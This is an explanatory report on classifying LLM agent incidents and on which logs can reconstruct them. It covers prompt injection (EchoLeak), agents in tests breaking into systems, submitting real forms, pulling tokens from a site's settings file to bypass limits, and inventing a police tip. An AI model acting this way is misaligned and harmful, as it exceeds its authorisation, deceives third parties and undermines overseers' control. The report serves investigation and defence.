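# Incidents Involving LLM Agents: How They Are Classified and What Monitoring Can Reconstruct

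## What is an LLM agent, and what records does it leave when it acts?

An LLM agent is software in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a database query or an email service. An LLM is a program that produces text in response to text. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write software, compile research and make purchases. Agents are also unreliable. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe agents that comply with malicious requests or fail to follow instructions, and they expect more incidents as use grows. An incident is, roughly, an event in which an agent's behaviour led to harm or to an effect that nobody authorised.

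Reconstructing what happened can be hard because an agent acts through machines that belong to different parties. One company runs the model, another (the *operator*) runs the agent built on it, and others may own the tools and the data. Each party keeps its own records, for different purposes and for different lengths of time.

### The parts and the loop

To send an email, a language model produces a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Other code then carries out the request. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Most of the code that runs tool calls is the *scaffold*, which Anthropic also calls the harness. The scaffold builds the text that goes to the model (the prompt), runs the tool calls that come back and returns the results. Prompts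 usually open with a system prompt, which gives the developer's standing instructions about the agent's role.

Besides the model and the scaffold, an agent relies on data stores, memory and credentials. Data stores hold documents or customer records. Memory, where an agent has it, consists of notes that the model writes to files during one run and reads in a later one. A *run* is everything the agent does on one task, from the first input to the last action. Credentials are the passwords and access tokens that let the agent use a database or a mail service, and they limit the damage it can do there. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's hosted agent service, describes an early design that ran model-written code in the same environment as the tokens. A malicious instruction could therefore expose the tokens just by getting the model to read its own environment.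 The engineers moved the tokens into a vault, and a separate proxy now fetches them and makes the call. As a result, the scaffold's records cannot show which credential the proxy used.

An LLM agent runs in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a request with the user's message and a description of each available tool. If the reply contains a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool and sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call or the model stops for another reason, such as a length limit. Because every request repeats what came before, the last request of a short run contains almost the whole run. The model receives a tool's description and results but not its code, so if the tool changes and its description doesn't, nothing in the prompt will show the change until the tool returns odd results.

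Long runs break this pattern when the text outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The scaffold may then replace older messages with a summary (*compaction*) or drop old tool results. Anthropic's engineers call these decisions irreversible, and the removed messages can be recovered only if they were stored elsewhere.

### Where the tools run

A tool's code can run on the same machine as the scaffold, on another machine across a network, or on the model provider's servers. Where it runs largely determines who can record the call. When a shell command or file search runs on the scaffold's machine, the operator may have the only records. When the scaffold calls a tool over a network, whoever runs the machine hosting the tool can also keep a record.

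Many agents reach tools of both sorts through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. The project's announcement of its July revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the agent application the host. The host creates one client for each server, and a server offers tools or data. The previous version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), defines two standard ways for client and server to communicate. In one, the client launches the server as a subprocess on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, so the messages need not cross a network. The other carries the messages over HTTP, the protocol of the web.

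A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is designed to receive only the information it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. This is sensible for privacy, but it means that a server's records can show a query without the reason for it. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July revision made each request even more self-contained by removing sessions and the session identifier that could link one client's calls to a server. The revision documents where a client can put tracing identifiers that would link those calls. It also deprecates the protocol's own logging feature and points developers to a local server's error output or to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does.

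For tools on its own servers, the provider runs its own loop, as Anthropic does for web search, web page fetching and code execution. One request from the operator can set off several searches before any reply comes back, and the reply shows the operator what ran. OpenAI's *MCP servers* describes a setup in which OpenAI calls a remote MCP server that the operator has named. OpenAI's *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool* explains that in ordinary function calling every action makes a round trip through the operator's backend, which these calls skip. The reply still gives the operator a record of the arguments sent and the output returned, but OpenAI's systems wrote that record and the operator's machines never handled the call. By default, OpenAI asks for approval before it shares data with such a server, but operators can switch this off.

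### A wrong email at an invented retailer

Suppose a retailer's support department runs an agent that answers customers' tickets. An outside provider hosts the model. The scaffold runs on the retailer's own server, along with a small program that searches the retailer's internal policy store. The customer database belongs to the retailer's customer-records team, and the agent reaches it over the network through an MCP server run by an outside supplier. The agent's database credential lets it read every customer's orders. The agent keeps no memory between tickets, and nobody approves its emails before they go out.

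1. A ticket about a late parcel arrives, with an attachment. The scaffold converts the attachment to text.
2. The scaffold sends the system prompt, the ticket, the attachment's text and the tool descriptions to the hosted model. The reply is a tool call that asks for a policy search.
3. The scaffold searches the policy store and gets back the passage on late deliveries.
4. The scaffold calls the model again with that passage added. The reply is a tool call for the customer database.
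5. The database query returns 40 rows where the department would expect one.
6. The scaffold calls the model a third time, now with the 40 rows in the prompt. The reply is a tool call that contains a finished email.
7. The scaffold hands the email to the company's mail service, which delivers it to the customer who wrote in. It contains another customer's order history. The run ends there, without a further model call.

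No component crashed or reported an error. The email sent data somewhere it had no need to go, and the scaffold had already done the same at step 6, when it sent other customers' orders to the model provider.

### Four candidate causes

The attachment may have contained a hidden instruction, such as white text on a white page asking for the orders of everyone in a certain street. In a *prompt injection*, an agent follows instructions in material it reads as if its user had given them. Ezell and colleagues discuss a real case, EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public advisories omit information that would show how and why the agent complied.

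The database tool may also have changed. OpenAI warns developers that MCP servers may update their tools' behaviour unexpectedly. The supplier could have changed the customer-number filter to match the first few digits instead of the whole number, so a query that returned one row last week would now return 40.

The scaffold requests the model by an *alias*, a name that the provider can attach to a new version without any change in the retailer's code. The provider switched this alias to a new version two days before the ticket arrived. The new version may differ in how it writes database queries or handles an unexpectedly long result.

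The model may instead have misread its input. It might have written too broad a query or mistaken another customer's rows for the right customer's. Ezell and colleagues include overlooked and misinterpreted information among the errors an agent can make. They stress that they use such labels to describe observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming human-like cognition.

The arguments of the tool call at step 5 narrow down the possible causes considerably. If they specify a single customer and 40 rows came back, the tool is the most likely cause. If they specify something broader, the tool did what was requested, and the more likely causes are the attachment, the new model version or a misreading. The causes can also combine. A changed tool may have returned the 40 rows, and the new version may then have picked one where the old version would have asked for clarification. A plain misreading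 is the hardest cause to establish because it leaves no distinctive trace, so the case for it rests mostly on ruling out the others.

### Logs, spans, traces and transcripts

A *log* is a series of timestamped messages from a program. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* cautions that these messages do not necessarily belong to a particular request and usually lack context, such as where a call came from. The mail service's log might show that a message was sent at 14:07 but not that an agent wrote it.

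A *span* records one timed operation, with a name, a duration and attributes such as a server's address or a status code. A *trace* links the spans that belong to one request as it passes through several services. For an agent, the natural unit to trace is a run. One span covers the whole run, and each model call and tool call has its own span beneath it.

A *transcript* is the ordered text of a run: the prompts, the model's written reasoning if someone kept it, the tool calls and their results. It differs from a trace, although one system may store both. A trace can time the database query to the millisecond without containing any of the 40 rows. Those rows would be in the transcript, which might have no timings. Anthropic's hosted service stores a session, which Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes as an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, sufficient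 to reconstruct a whole run. The written reasoning in a transcript needs some care because it does not always match the process that led to the action, as Ezell and colleagues note.

Where these records are stored affects whether they survive a failure. Anthropic's engineers at first kept the scaffold, the session and the agent's workspace in one container, an isolated environment on a server. When a container failed, the session was lost. From outside, engineers couldn't tell a bug in the scaffold from a lost network packet or a failed container, and to investigate, they had to open a container that often also held users' data. The later design stores the session outside both the scaffold and the workspace.

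### Who holds the records, and for how long

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and operators store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and identifiers, and keep them longer when an investigation needs it. Model providers keep their records for a shorter time by default. OpenAI retains abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days, and lets approved customers exclude their content. Data that an operator sends to an outside MCP server falls under that server's own retention policy.

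Anthropic's terms are similar. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic deletes what passes through its programming interface within 30 days, but can keep content that its classifiers flag as a breach of its usage policy for up to two years. Some customers have agreements under which the company stores nothing. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* removed that option for Anthropic's most capable models from 9 June 2026, and the company now keeps their prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform. If the retailer hears about the email six weeks later, the provider may no longer have a copy of the three model calls, so the retailer can rely only on the text it saved itself.

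Who holds which records also depends on the agent's design. If the retailer had used a hosted agent service, the history of the run would be stored on the provider's servers. Anthropic's service lets the operator fetch that history in full. With the retailer's own scaffold, the support department is the operator. The supplier is the tool owner for the database connection, the retailer's IT department is the tool owner for the mail service, and the customer-records team owns the data. Each record in the table exists only if its holder set up the system to keep it.

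| Step | Record it may leave | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ticket and attachment arrive | Ticket text, original file, time of arrival | Operator |
| 2. First model call | Full prompt and reply, model alias requested, version that answered | Operator; model provider, for a limited time |
| 3. Policy search | Search terms and passages returned; error output of the local search program | Operator |
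| 4. Second model call | Prompt with the policy passage; reply with the database request | Operator; model provider, for a limited time |
| 5. Database query returns 40 rows | Arguments sent and rows returned | Operator |
| | Request log and change history of the MCP server | Tool owner (supplier) |
| | Query log with the account used and the number of rows | Data owner |
| 6. Third model call | Prompt with all 40 rows; reply with the text of the email | Operator; model provider, for a limited time |
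| 7. Email goes out | Tool call with recipient and text | Operator |
| | Delivery log and copy of the sent message | Tool owner (IT department) |

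## When does something an agent did count as an incident?

The retailer's staff would gather the records in that table only if somebody decided that the wrong email was an incident. Published definitions differ on whether it was, because some require harm and others require a broken security rule. Laws that require companies to report incidents set a much higher threshold than either kind of definition.

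### Definitions that require harm

A common starting point is the OECD's definition, which Ezell and colleagues quote in full. It defines an AI *incident* as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms that count are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, harm to property, communities or the environment, and violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. An AI *hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

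Ezell and colleagues define an incident more briefly, as an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. Their definition has no list of harms, so an investigator has to decide whether a customer's wasted afternoon counts. It also mentions only use, while the OECD's includes development. That difference could matter a good deal, because several of the most discussed events of 2026 happened while companies were testing their models.

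A *near miss* is an event that would have caused harm if luck or a safeguard had not intervened. Ezell and colleagues point out that aviation, healthcare and industry record near misses alongside accidents. Their method of analysis also works for hazards. The OECD's sense of "hazard" includes near misses, but a hazard can also exist before anything has happened. The retailer's database credential, which let the agent read every customer's orders, was a hazard from the day someone issued it.

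In practice, the harm test can be applied broadly. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI and uses AI to label them. One entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, concerns tests in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. According to the AI-written explanation, this was an incident because the unauthorised access resulted in "harm to property and security breaches". That comes close to treating a breach as harm in itself, even if nothing was damaged or lost. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents are not its official views, but anyone who uses the monitor's totals is still relying on its labels.

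### Definitions that require a broken rule

Security teams usually don't require harm before they call something an incident. Many of them follow guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which takes its current definition from federal law. Under that definition, a security incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. An occurrence also counts if it violates, or is about to violate, a law, a security policy or an acceptable-use policy.

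An older NIST standard, FIPS 200 of 2006, omits the words "without lawful authority" and also covers potential jeopardy. Both wordings lead to the same answer for an ordinary break-in, but the answers can differ for an agent's action, because agents usually act with credentials that somebody gave them on purpose.

It can also be unclear whose authority counts. An agent's credentials may permit an action that its instructions forbid, and its instructions may permit an action that the owner of the affected website would not accept. Employers can leave many rules unwritten for human staff and rely on their common sense, but an agent may do something that nobody thought to forbid, and then the policy test gives no clear result.

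### What the law makes companies report

The EU's AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

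The item on fundamental rights is the only one that doesn't include death or the word "serious", so read literally, it would cover a minor infringement.

The Act requires incident reports only for certain kinds of system. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties have little practical effect yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report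 serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its term is *critical safety incident*, and it too covers four things:

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorisation, where this results in death or bodily injury
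- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single event
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Deception is the only item that requires no actual harm. Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting.

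### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated process in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model submitted a tip about one of the killings, describing a sighting it had invented. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch.

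Anthropic had barred the model from buying things, opening or logging in to accounts, giving out personal details and making destructive submissions, but it had not ruled out forms in general. A reader could argue that a false lead in a murder case is destructive, but the examples around that word suggest that Anthropic meant something else.

The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why, so we can't tell whether the filter would catch another one. The filter also didn't alert anyone. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*, reported for the Associated Press that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's tip records, which confirmed the company's account.

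According to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, shut down the process and added a validation step for future tests. It alerted the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The alert came 81 days after the tip, and 72 of those days passed before Anthropic discovered it. A legal deadline that runs from discovery would have covered only the remaining nine. The tip came nowhere near the threshold of either California's or New York's law, but if it had met both, Anthropic would have met California's 15-day limit and missed New York's 72-hour limit.

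Whether the tip was an incident depends on the definition. Under the OECD's definition, it was most naturally a hazard, because it could have led detectives to follow a false lead or question an innocent person. Under NIST's, the answer is less clear. The police found no sign of a breach, and anyone may use the form, but a fabricated statement in a police database does affect the integrity of the information there. Anthropic and the police disagreed about the severity. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, while the police said that their own safeguards had limited it and that this did not make the fabrication less serious.

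### The other cases in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts the actions into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Some cases involved federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency but named no organisation, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems.

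Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes two cases in more detail. In the first, testers asked an unreleased research model to fill out a practice version of a government form. When the practice version failed to open, or the model accidentally closed it, the model went to the agency's website and submitted the real form. This happened several times in the same evaluation. In the second, testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to work out where a photograph was taken. The model tried a local government's property map, but its ability to click through web pages was restricted. It found access tokens in the website's settings file and used them to fetch the map data directly from the server.

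Anthropic describes most of these behaviours as persistence, in which the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The false tip doesn't fit that description well, since nothing had blocked the model. The company is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it has also cut live web access for internal evaluations. AFP adds that this will last until the company has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

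### What Washington has required since October 2026

Anthropic's disclosure led to something close to a federal reporting duty. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays a report by the news site Axios on a statement from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that President Trump had set up days earlier to coordinate federal AI policy. According to the statement, AI companies have a national security obligation to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

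It is unclear which law imposes the duty. Six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that promises internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as voluntary. An executive order issued the same day directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, finds that the order imposes no obligations on private parties, but notes that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that never signed them.

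The task force met on 12 November. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that its vice chair spoke of progress on national standards for developers' safety-incident reports, which implies that the standards were unfinished even though the White House had already told laboratories to report incidents. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, adds that officials urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage companies to report. A month earlier, the task force had warned of unspecified consequences for companies that did not report incidents.

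### Three hard cases

The definitions differ most clearly on cases where an agent causes harm using authorised access, or acts without authorisation but causes no harm. Ezell and colleagues mention a user who gave an agent remote access to his computer, after which the agent made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. In the property-map case, the model used tokens that nobody had given it but did no apparent damage. In the false-tip case, another system stopped the failure.

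| Definition | Unusable computer | Property-map tokens | False homicide tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident (harm to property) | Hazard at most | Hazard |
| Ezell and colleagues | Incident | Not an incident without harm | Near miss |
| NIST, current wording | Doubtful, since the user granted access | Incident | Arguable |
| EU "serious incident" | Only if the harm to property is serious | No | No |
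| SB 53 and RAISE | No | No | No |

Under NIST's current wording, it is unclear whether the unusable computer counts as an incident, because of the phrase about lawful authority. The user gave the agent access but presumably did not agree to lose the use of his computer. It was an incident if his permission to log in covered only what he wanted done, but not if it covered everything the agent did afterward. Under FIPS 200 it counts as an incident either way, because the computer's availability suffered.

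A small change in the facts could turn the property-map case from a hazard into an incident under the OECD's definition. Anthropic's category also includes data available only for a fee. An agent that skips a fee deprives the owner of money, which is arguably harm to property even if the fee is only a few dollars.

A definition that counts either harm or an unauthorised effect covers all three cases. It works better for agents than a test of whether someone authorised the *action*. Anthropic's instructions left the model free to submit forms, but nobody authorised a false statement to the police. The definition also produces a much longer list of incidents, most of them minor. That list would be a poor basis for fines, but it is worth having for an investigator. The false tip exposed a gap in the instructions that could have let a worse submission through, and a team that waited for harm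 would have had no reason to look for it. Investigators can record severity separately.

### Applying the definitions to the wrong email

The invented retailer's email is an easier case in most respects. Where data protection law protects a fundamental right, as in the EU, disclosing one customer's order history to another likely meets the OECD's definition. It also meets Ezell and colleagues' definition if loss of privacy counts as harm, and leaked private information is one of their leading examples. Under NIST's definition, the information lost its confidentiality, and any sensible policy forbids sending it to a stranger.

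The NIST definition also covers events that a harm test might miss. At step 6, the scaffold sent other customers' orders to the model provider. If the retailer's policy or its contract with the provider forbids this, a security incident had occurred before the email was written. If a filter on the mail server had then blocked the email, the department might have recorded a near miss and closed the case, even though the orders had already gone to an outside company.

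The AI Act would probably not require the retailer to report anything. A support agent that answers questions about parcels is not a high-risk system, so the reporting duty would not apply even after December 2027. The model provider might have to report the email if its model is among the most capable and the email counts as an infringement of fundamental rights, but it would have no obvious way to know that the email went to the wrong person. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not apply.

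The General Data Protection Regulation, an older law, is more likely to apply. If the retailer serves customers in the EU, it must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal-data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. That exception might cover a list of garden tools, but probably not a list of medicines. None of these answers depends on whether a hidden instruction, a changed tool, a new model version or a misreading produced the email.

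### What one incident consists of

Even people who agree on a definition can report different totals, because one event may involve several runs, agents or victims. In July, for example, Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into outside systems during its cybersecurity tests. According to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, the company had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and identified three incidents involving six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The total is three when counting affected organisations and six when counting runs. The OECD's monitor groups all three organisations in one entry, which makes the total one.

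Rates vary even more, since they also depend on the denominator. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one per 47,000, and six is one per 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the July search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. Four in 481 million is about one per 120 million. The rate fell because the pool of transcripts changed, with no improvement in the models' behaviour. The July search covered runs in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, while the wider one deliberately included a great deal of other material, such as the logs of subagents (agents that work on part of another agent's task). The narrower pool is the better denominator for estimating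 how often a model breaks out when it has the chance.

The October cases raise the same problem. Aydogan cites a State Department official as saying that one of Anthropic's test models submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through a public form. The department processed none of them. This may be the practice-form case that Mint describes, though Anthropic named no agency. The applications count as 20 incidents if each form is counted separately, two if they are grouped by month, and one if they are grouped by agency or type of behaviour.

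For the retailer, the wrong email involved one run, one recipient and one customer whose history reached a stranger, as well as the customers whose orders went to the model provider. If the supplier's changed filter was the cause, the agent may have made the same mistake on a dozen other tickets, and the supplier's other clients may have been affected too. With a dozen more wrong emails, a retailer counting emails would report 13 incidents, while a supplier counting causes would report one. Data-protection notices partly address this by including the approximate numbers of people and records affected. An agent incident report could also include the numbers of runs and agents, so that readers could count in whichever unit they need.

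## How can an agent incident be classified?

A supplier that counts causes has to identify each cause and choose a name for it. Some published schemes provide names for weaknesses in a system, while others cover bugs in code, methods of attack, or the actions of a model. Two people can therefore agree on everything that happened in the case of the retailer's email and still label it differently.

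### Five questions a label can answer

An incident can be classified by what harm resulted, where the fault arose, how it spread, whether anyone authorised the action, or whether an attacker took part. One of these rarely determines the others. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, for instance, caused no known harm and involved no attacker. The fault lay partly in Anthropic's instructions and partly in the model, the tip reached the police's records, and nobody had authorised a false statement. Labelling the incident only as "false information" would leave out almost all of these details.

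Public databases mostly record the harm an incident caused, because they depend on news reports and voluntary submissions. According to Ezell and colleagues, the AI Incident Database sorts incidents by sector, area of risk, type of harm and stage of development. It also assigns technical causes, but these are broad. The cause it listed for a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities was "distributional bias", which leaves open whether, for example, poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers had skewed its training.

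They also repeat an example from other researchers in which the same self-driving vehicle has two accidents, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misidentified stop sign. A database could file both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause, even though engineers would have to fix different parts of the vehicle.

Authorisation has become more prominent in security work. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community, publishes a ranked list of security risks for LLM applications. One of them is *excessive agency*, giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of the list on 2 September, and *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Like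 "hazard", the term describes a condition that exists before anything goes wrong, and it applies to the retailer's database credential.

### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for classifying incidents by where a fault arose and how it led to the incident. They adapted it from accident investigation, where aviation investigators sort causes into four levels: an organisation's practices, unsafe supervision, the conditions before an unsafe act, and the act itself. The version for agents has three categories: system factors, contextual factors, and cognitive errors. The first two make cognitive errors more likely, and cognitive errors are closest to the incident in the chain of causes.

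*System factors* stay the same from one use of the agent to the next, so a single one can produce a whole class of incidents. The framework lists four kinds:

- **Training and feedback data:** The data may be false, unrepresentative or deliberately poisoned. Feedback may reward answers that please people over answers that are correct.
- **Learning methods:** The procedures that adjust a model can make it memorise private information, forget something important or learn the wrong goal.
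- **System prompt:** The standing instructions may say too little about the agent's role or encourage bad behaviour. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
- **Scaffolding:** The code around the model may fail outright or do its job badly, for example by missing some of the prompt injections it is supposed to catch.

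*Contextual factors* are specific to a particular deployment or run and concern the task, the tools or the information. A task may be vague, contain conflicting instructions or have too small a budget. A tool may be unavailable, faulty or insecure, or may give the agent more access than it needs. Information may be inaccessible, wrong or malicious. In one of the paper's examples, a support agent that looks up customers' orders gives generic advice whenever a rate limit blocks the lookup.

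*Cognitive errors* are flaws in what the agent did with its inputs. The framework divides them among four functions, which an agent performs in order and repeats for each new task. To illustrate them, Ezell and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that has to add payments through the company Stripe to a website:

- **Observation:** The assistant overlooks a payment route that already exists in the code and plans a duplicate.
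- **Understanding:** It doesn't grasp what a subscription involves, so it fails to realise that it must bill customers repeatedly.
- **Decision-making:** It builds its own form for card details, although Stripe's ready-made one carries less security risk.
- **Action execution:** It chooses a sound plan but leaves out the code that handles errors.

The term "cognitive error" also covers cases where an agent does the wrong task well, such as manipulating a customer into buying a product instead of finding one that suits them.

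The categories overlap. For example, a reward function, which scores a model's behaviour during training, is part of the system but also encodes the task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a fix. This is sensible within one company, where a developer may be able to change the reward and an operator may be able to change the task. It works less well for comparing incidents across companies, because two investigators can follow the advice and still put the same fault in different categories.

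### What the framework can and can't settle about EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, the flaw that let a malicious email extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Two system factors are fairly clear from what happened. The scaffolding did not filter out the malicious email, and it did not stop the assistant from sharing confidential information with an untrusted outsider. But Microsoft has not published the scaffolding's design, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a filter failed or there was no suitable filter.

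The contextual factor is the email, which an attacker could send to an inbox that Copilot could read. It remains unclear what wording an email needed to have this effect, so outsiders can't judge how much of the risk a filter on certain phrases would remove.

The cognitive error could be a failure of understanding, in which Copilot did not distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or a failure of decision-making, in which it recognised that the commands came from someone else and obeyed them anyway. Clearer marking of outside text might help with a failure of understanding but would do little if Copilot had already identified the source.

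To decide between them, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's written reasoning. They would also need the change history of Copilot's defences to judge whether Microsoft's patch removed the cause or only blocked this attack. The framework supplied none of these records, but it broke the vague question of why Copilot complied into several questions that investigators could answer with specific records.

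### Faults in the software around the model

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) built the categories in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* from bug reports. They searched GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs, for popular agent projects that were active as of June 2025, and kept the 40 that were written in Python and were actually agent software. They then used keyword filters and the model GPT-4.1 to remove reports that did not concern bugs, which left 13,602 resolved reports and accepted fixes. On 68 items the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4.1 was right 83% of the time and caught 97% of the real bugs.

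They drew a random sample of 385 faults from this pool. Two of the researchers read them in batches of 25, described each fault, and grouped the descriptions into progressively broader categories. They identified 34 fault types in 14 categories and four dimensions.

| Dimension | Faults | Largest category |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Reasoning & Control | 86 | Exchanges with the language model (48) |
| Context & Memory | 67 | Interpreting inputs (59) |
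| Tooling, Integration & Actuation | 62 | Files, databases and other shared resources (21) |
| System Infrastructure & Reliability | 155 | Software dependencies and environment (72) |

The four totals add up to 370, 15 fewer than the sample. The largest category concerns the outside software packages that an agent's code relies on, which may be missing, incompatible or changed. Only 11 faults concerned tool calls themselves. The researchers also assigned root causes to the faults. The most common, at 28%, was a mismatch in data formats, where one component passes data in a form that the next one does not expect.

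These proportions describe what developers report and fix, which is a poor guide to what harms people. Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build agents, and only 37 came from finished applications. Developers file GitHub reports when a package won't install, but customers don't file them when they receive a stranger's order history. The researchers also treated problems that nobody could reproduce as noise. A model that misreads a table once may read it correctly the next time, so the study would tend to discard this kind of fault, which is the hardest to establish in the retailer's case.

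To check the categories, Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 practitioners, a little under half of whom had at least a year's experience with agents. They rated the relevance of each fault type from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.97, and 122 said the taxonomy broadly matched their experience. The survey is good evidence that the faults are familiar, but it didn't test whether two engineers would give the same fault the same label.

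The survey's criticisms are more useful for classifying incidents. One respondent wrote that many failures are "cases where the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong". The retailer's email is an example, since every message in the run had the right format. Other respondents wanted clearer categories for coordination between agents, for workflows that stall while waiting for human approval, and for agents that keep calling services after finishing their task.

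### Risks, attacks and actions

OWASP also publishes a list specifically for agents. OWASP (2025) released the current edition, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, in December 2025 after consulting more than 100 experts and practitioners. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, connect its ten entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, to incidents or typical failures:

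- **ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack:** Hidden prompts turn an assistant into a means of stealing data. EchoLeak is the example.
- **ASI02, Tool Misuse:** An agent uses a legitimate tool destructively.
- **ASI03, Identity & Privilege Abuse:** Leaked credentials let an agent operate far beyond its intended scope.
- **ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities:** Someone poisons a component that the agent loads while it runs, such as an MCP server.
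- **ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution:** Instructions in ordinary language lead to an attacker's code running on a machine.
- **ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning:** Planted information changes an agent's behaviour long after the interaction that introduced it.
- **ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication:** Forged messages between agents misdirect a whole group.
- **ASI08, Cascading Failures:** A false signal passes through automated systems and does more damage as it spreads.
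- **ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation:** Confident explanations persuade people to approve harmful actions.
- **ASI10, Rogue Agents:** An agent shows misalignment, concealment or self-directed action.

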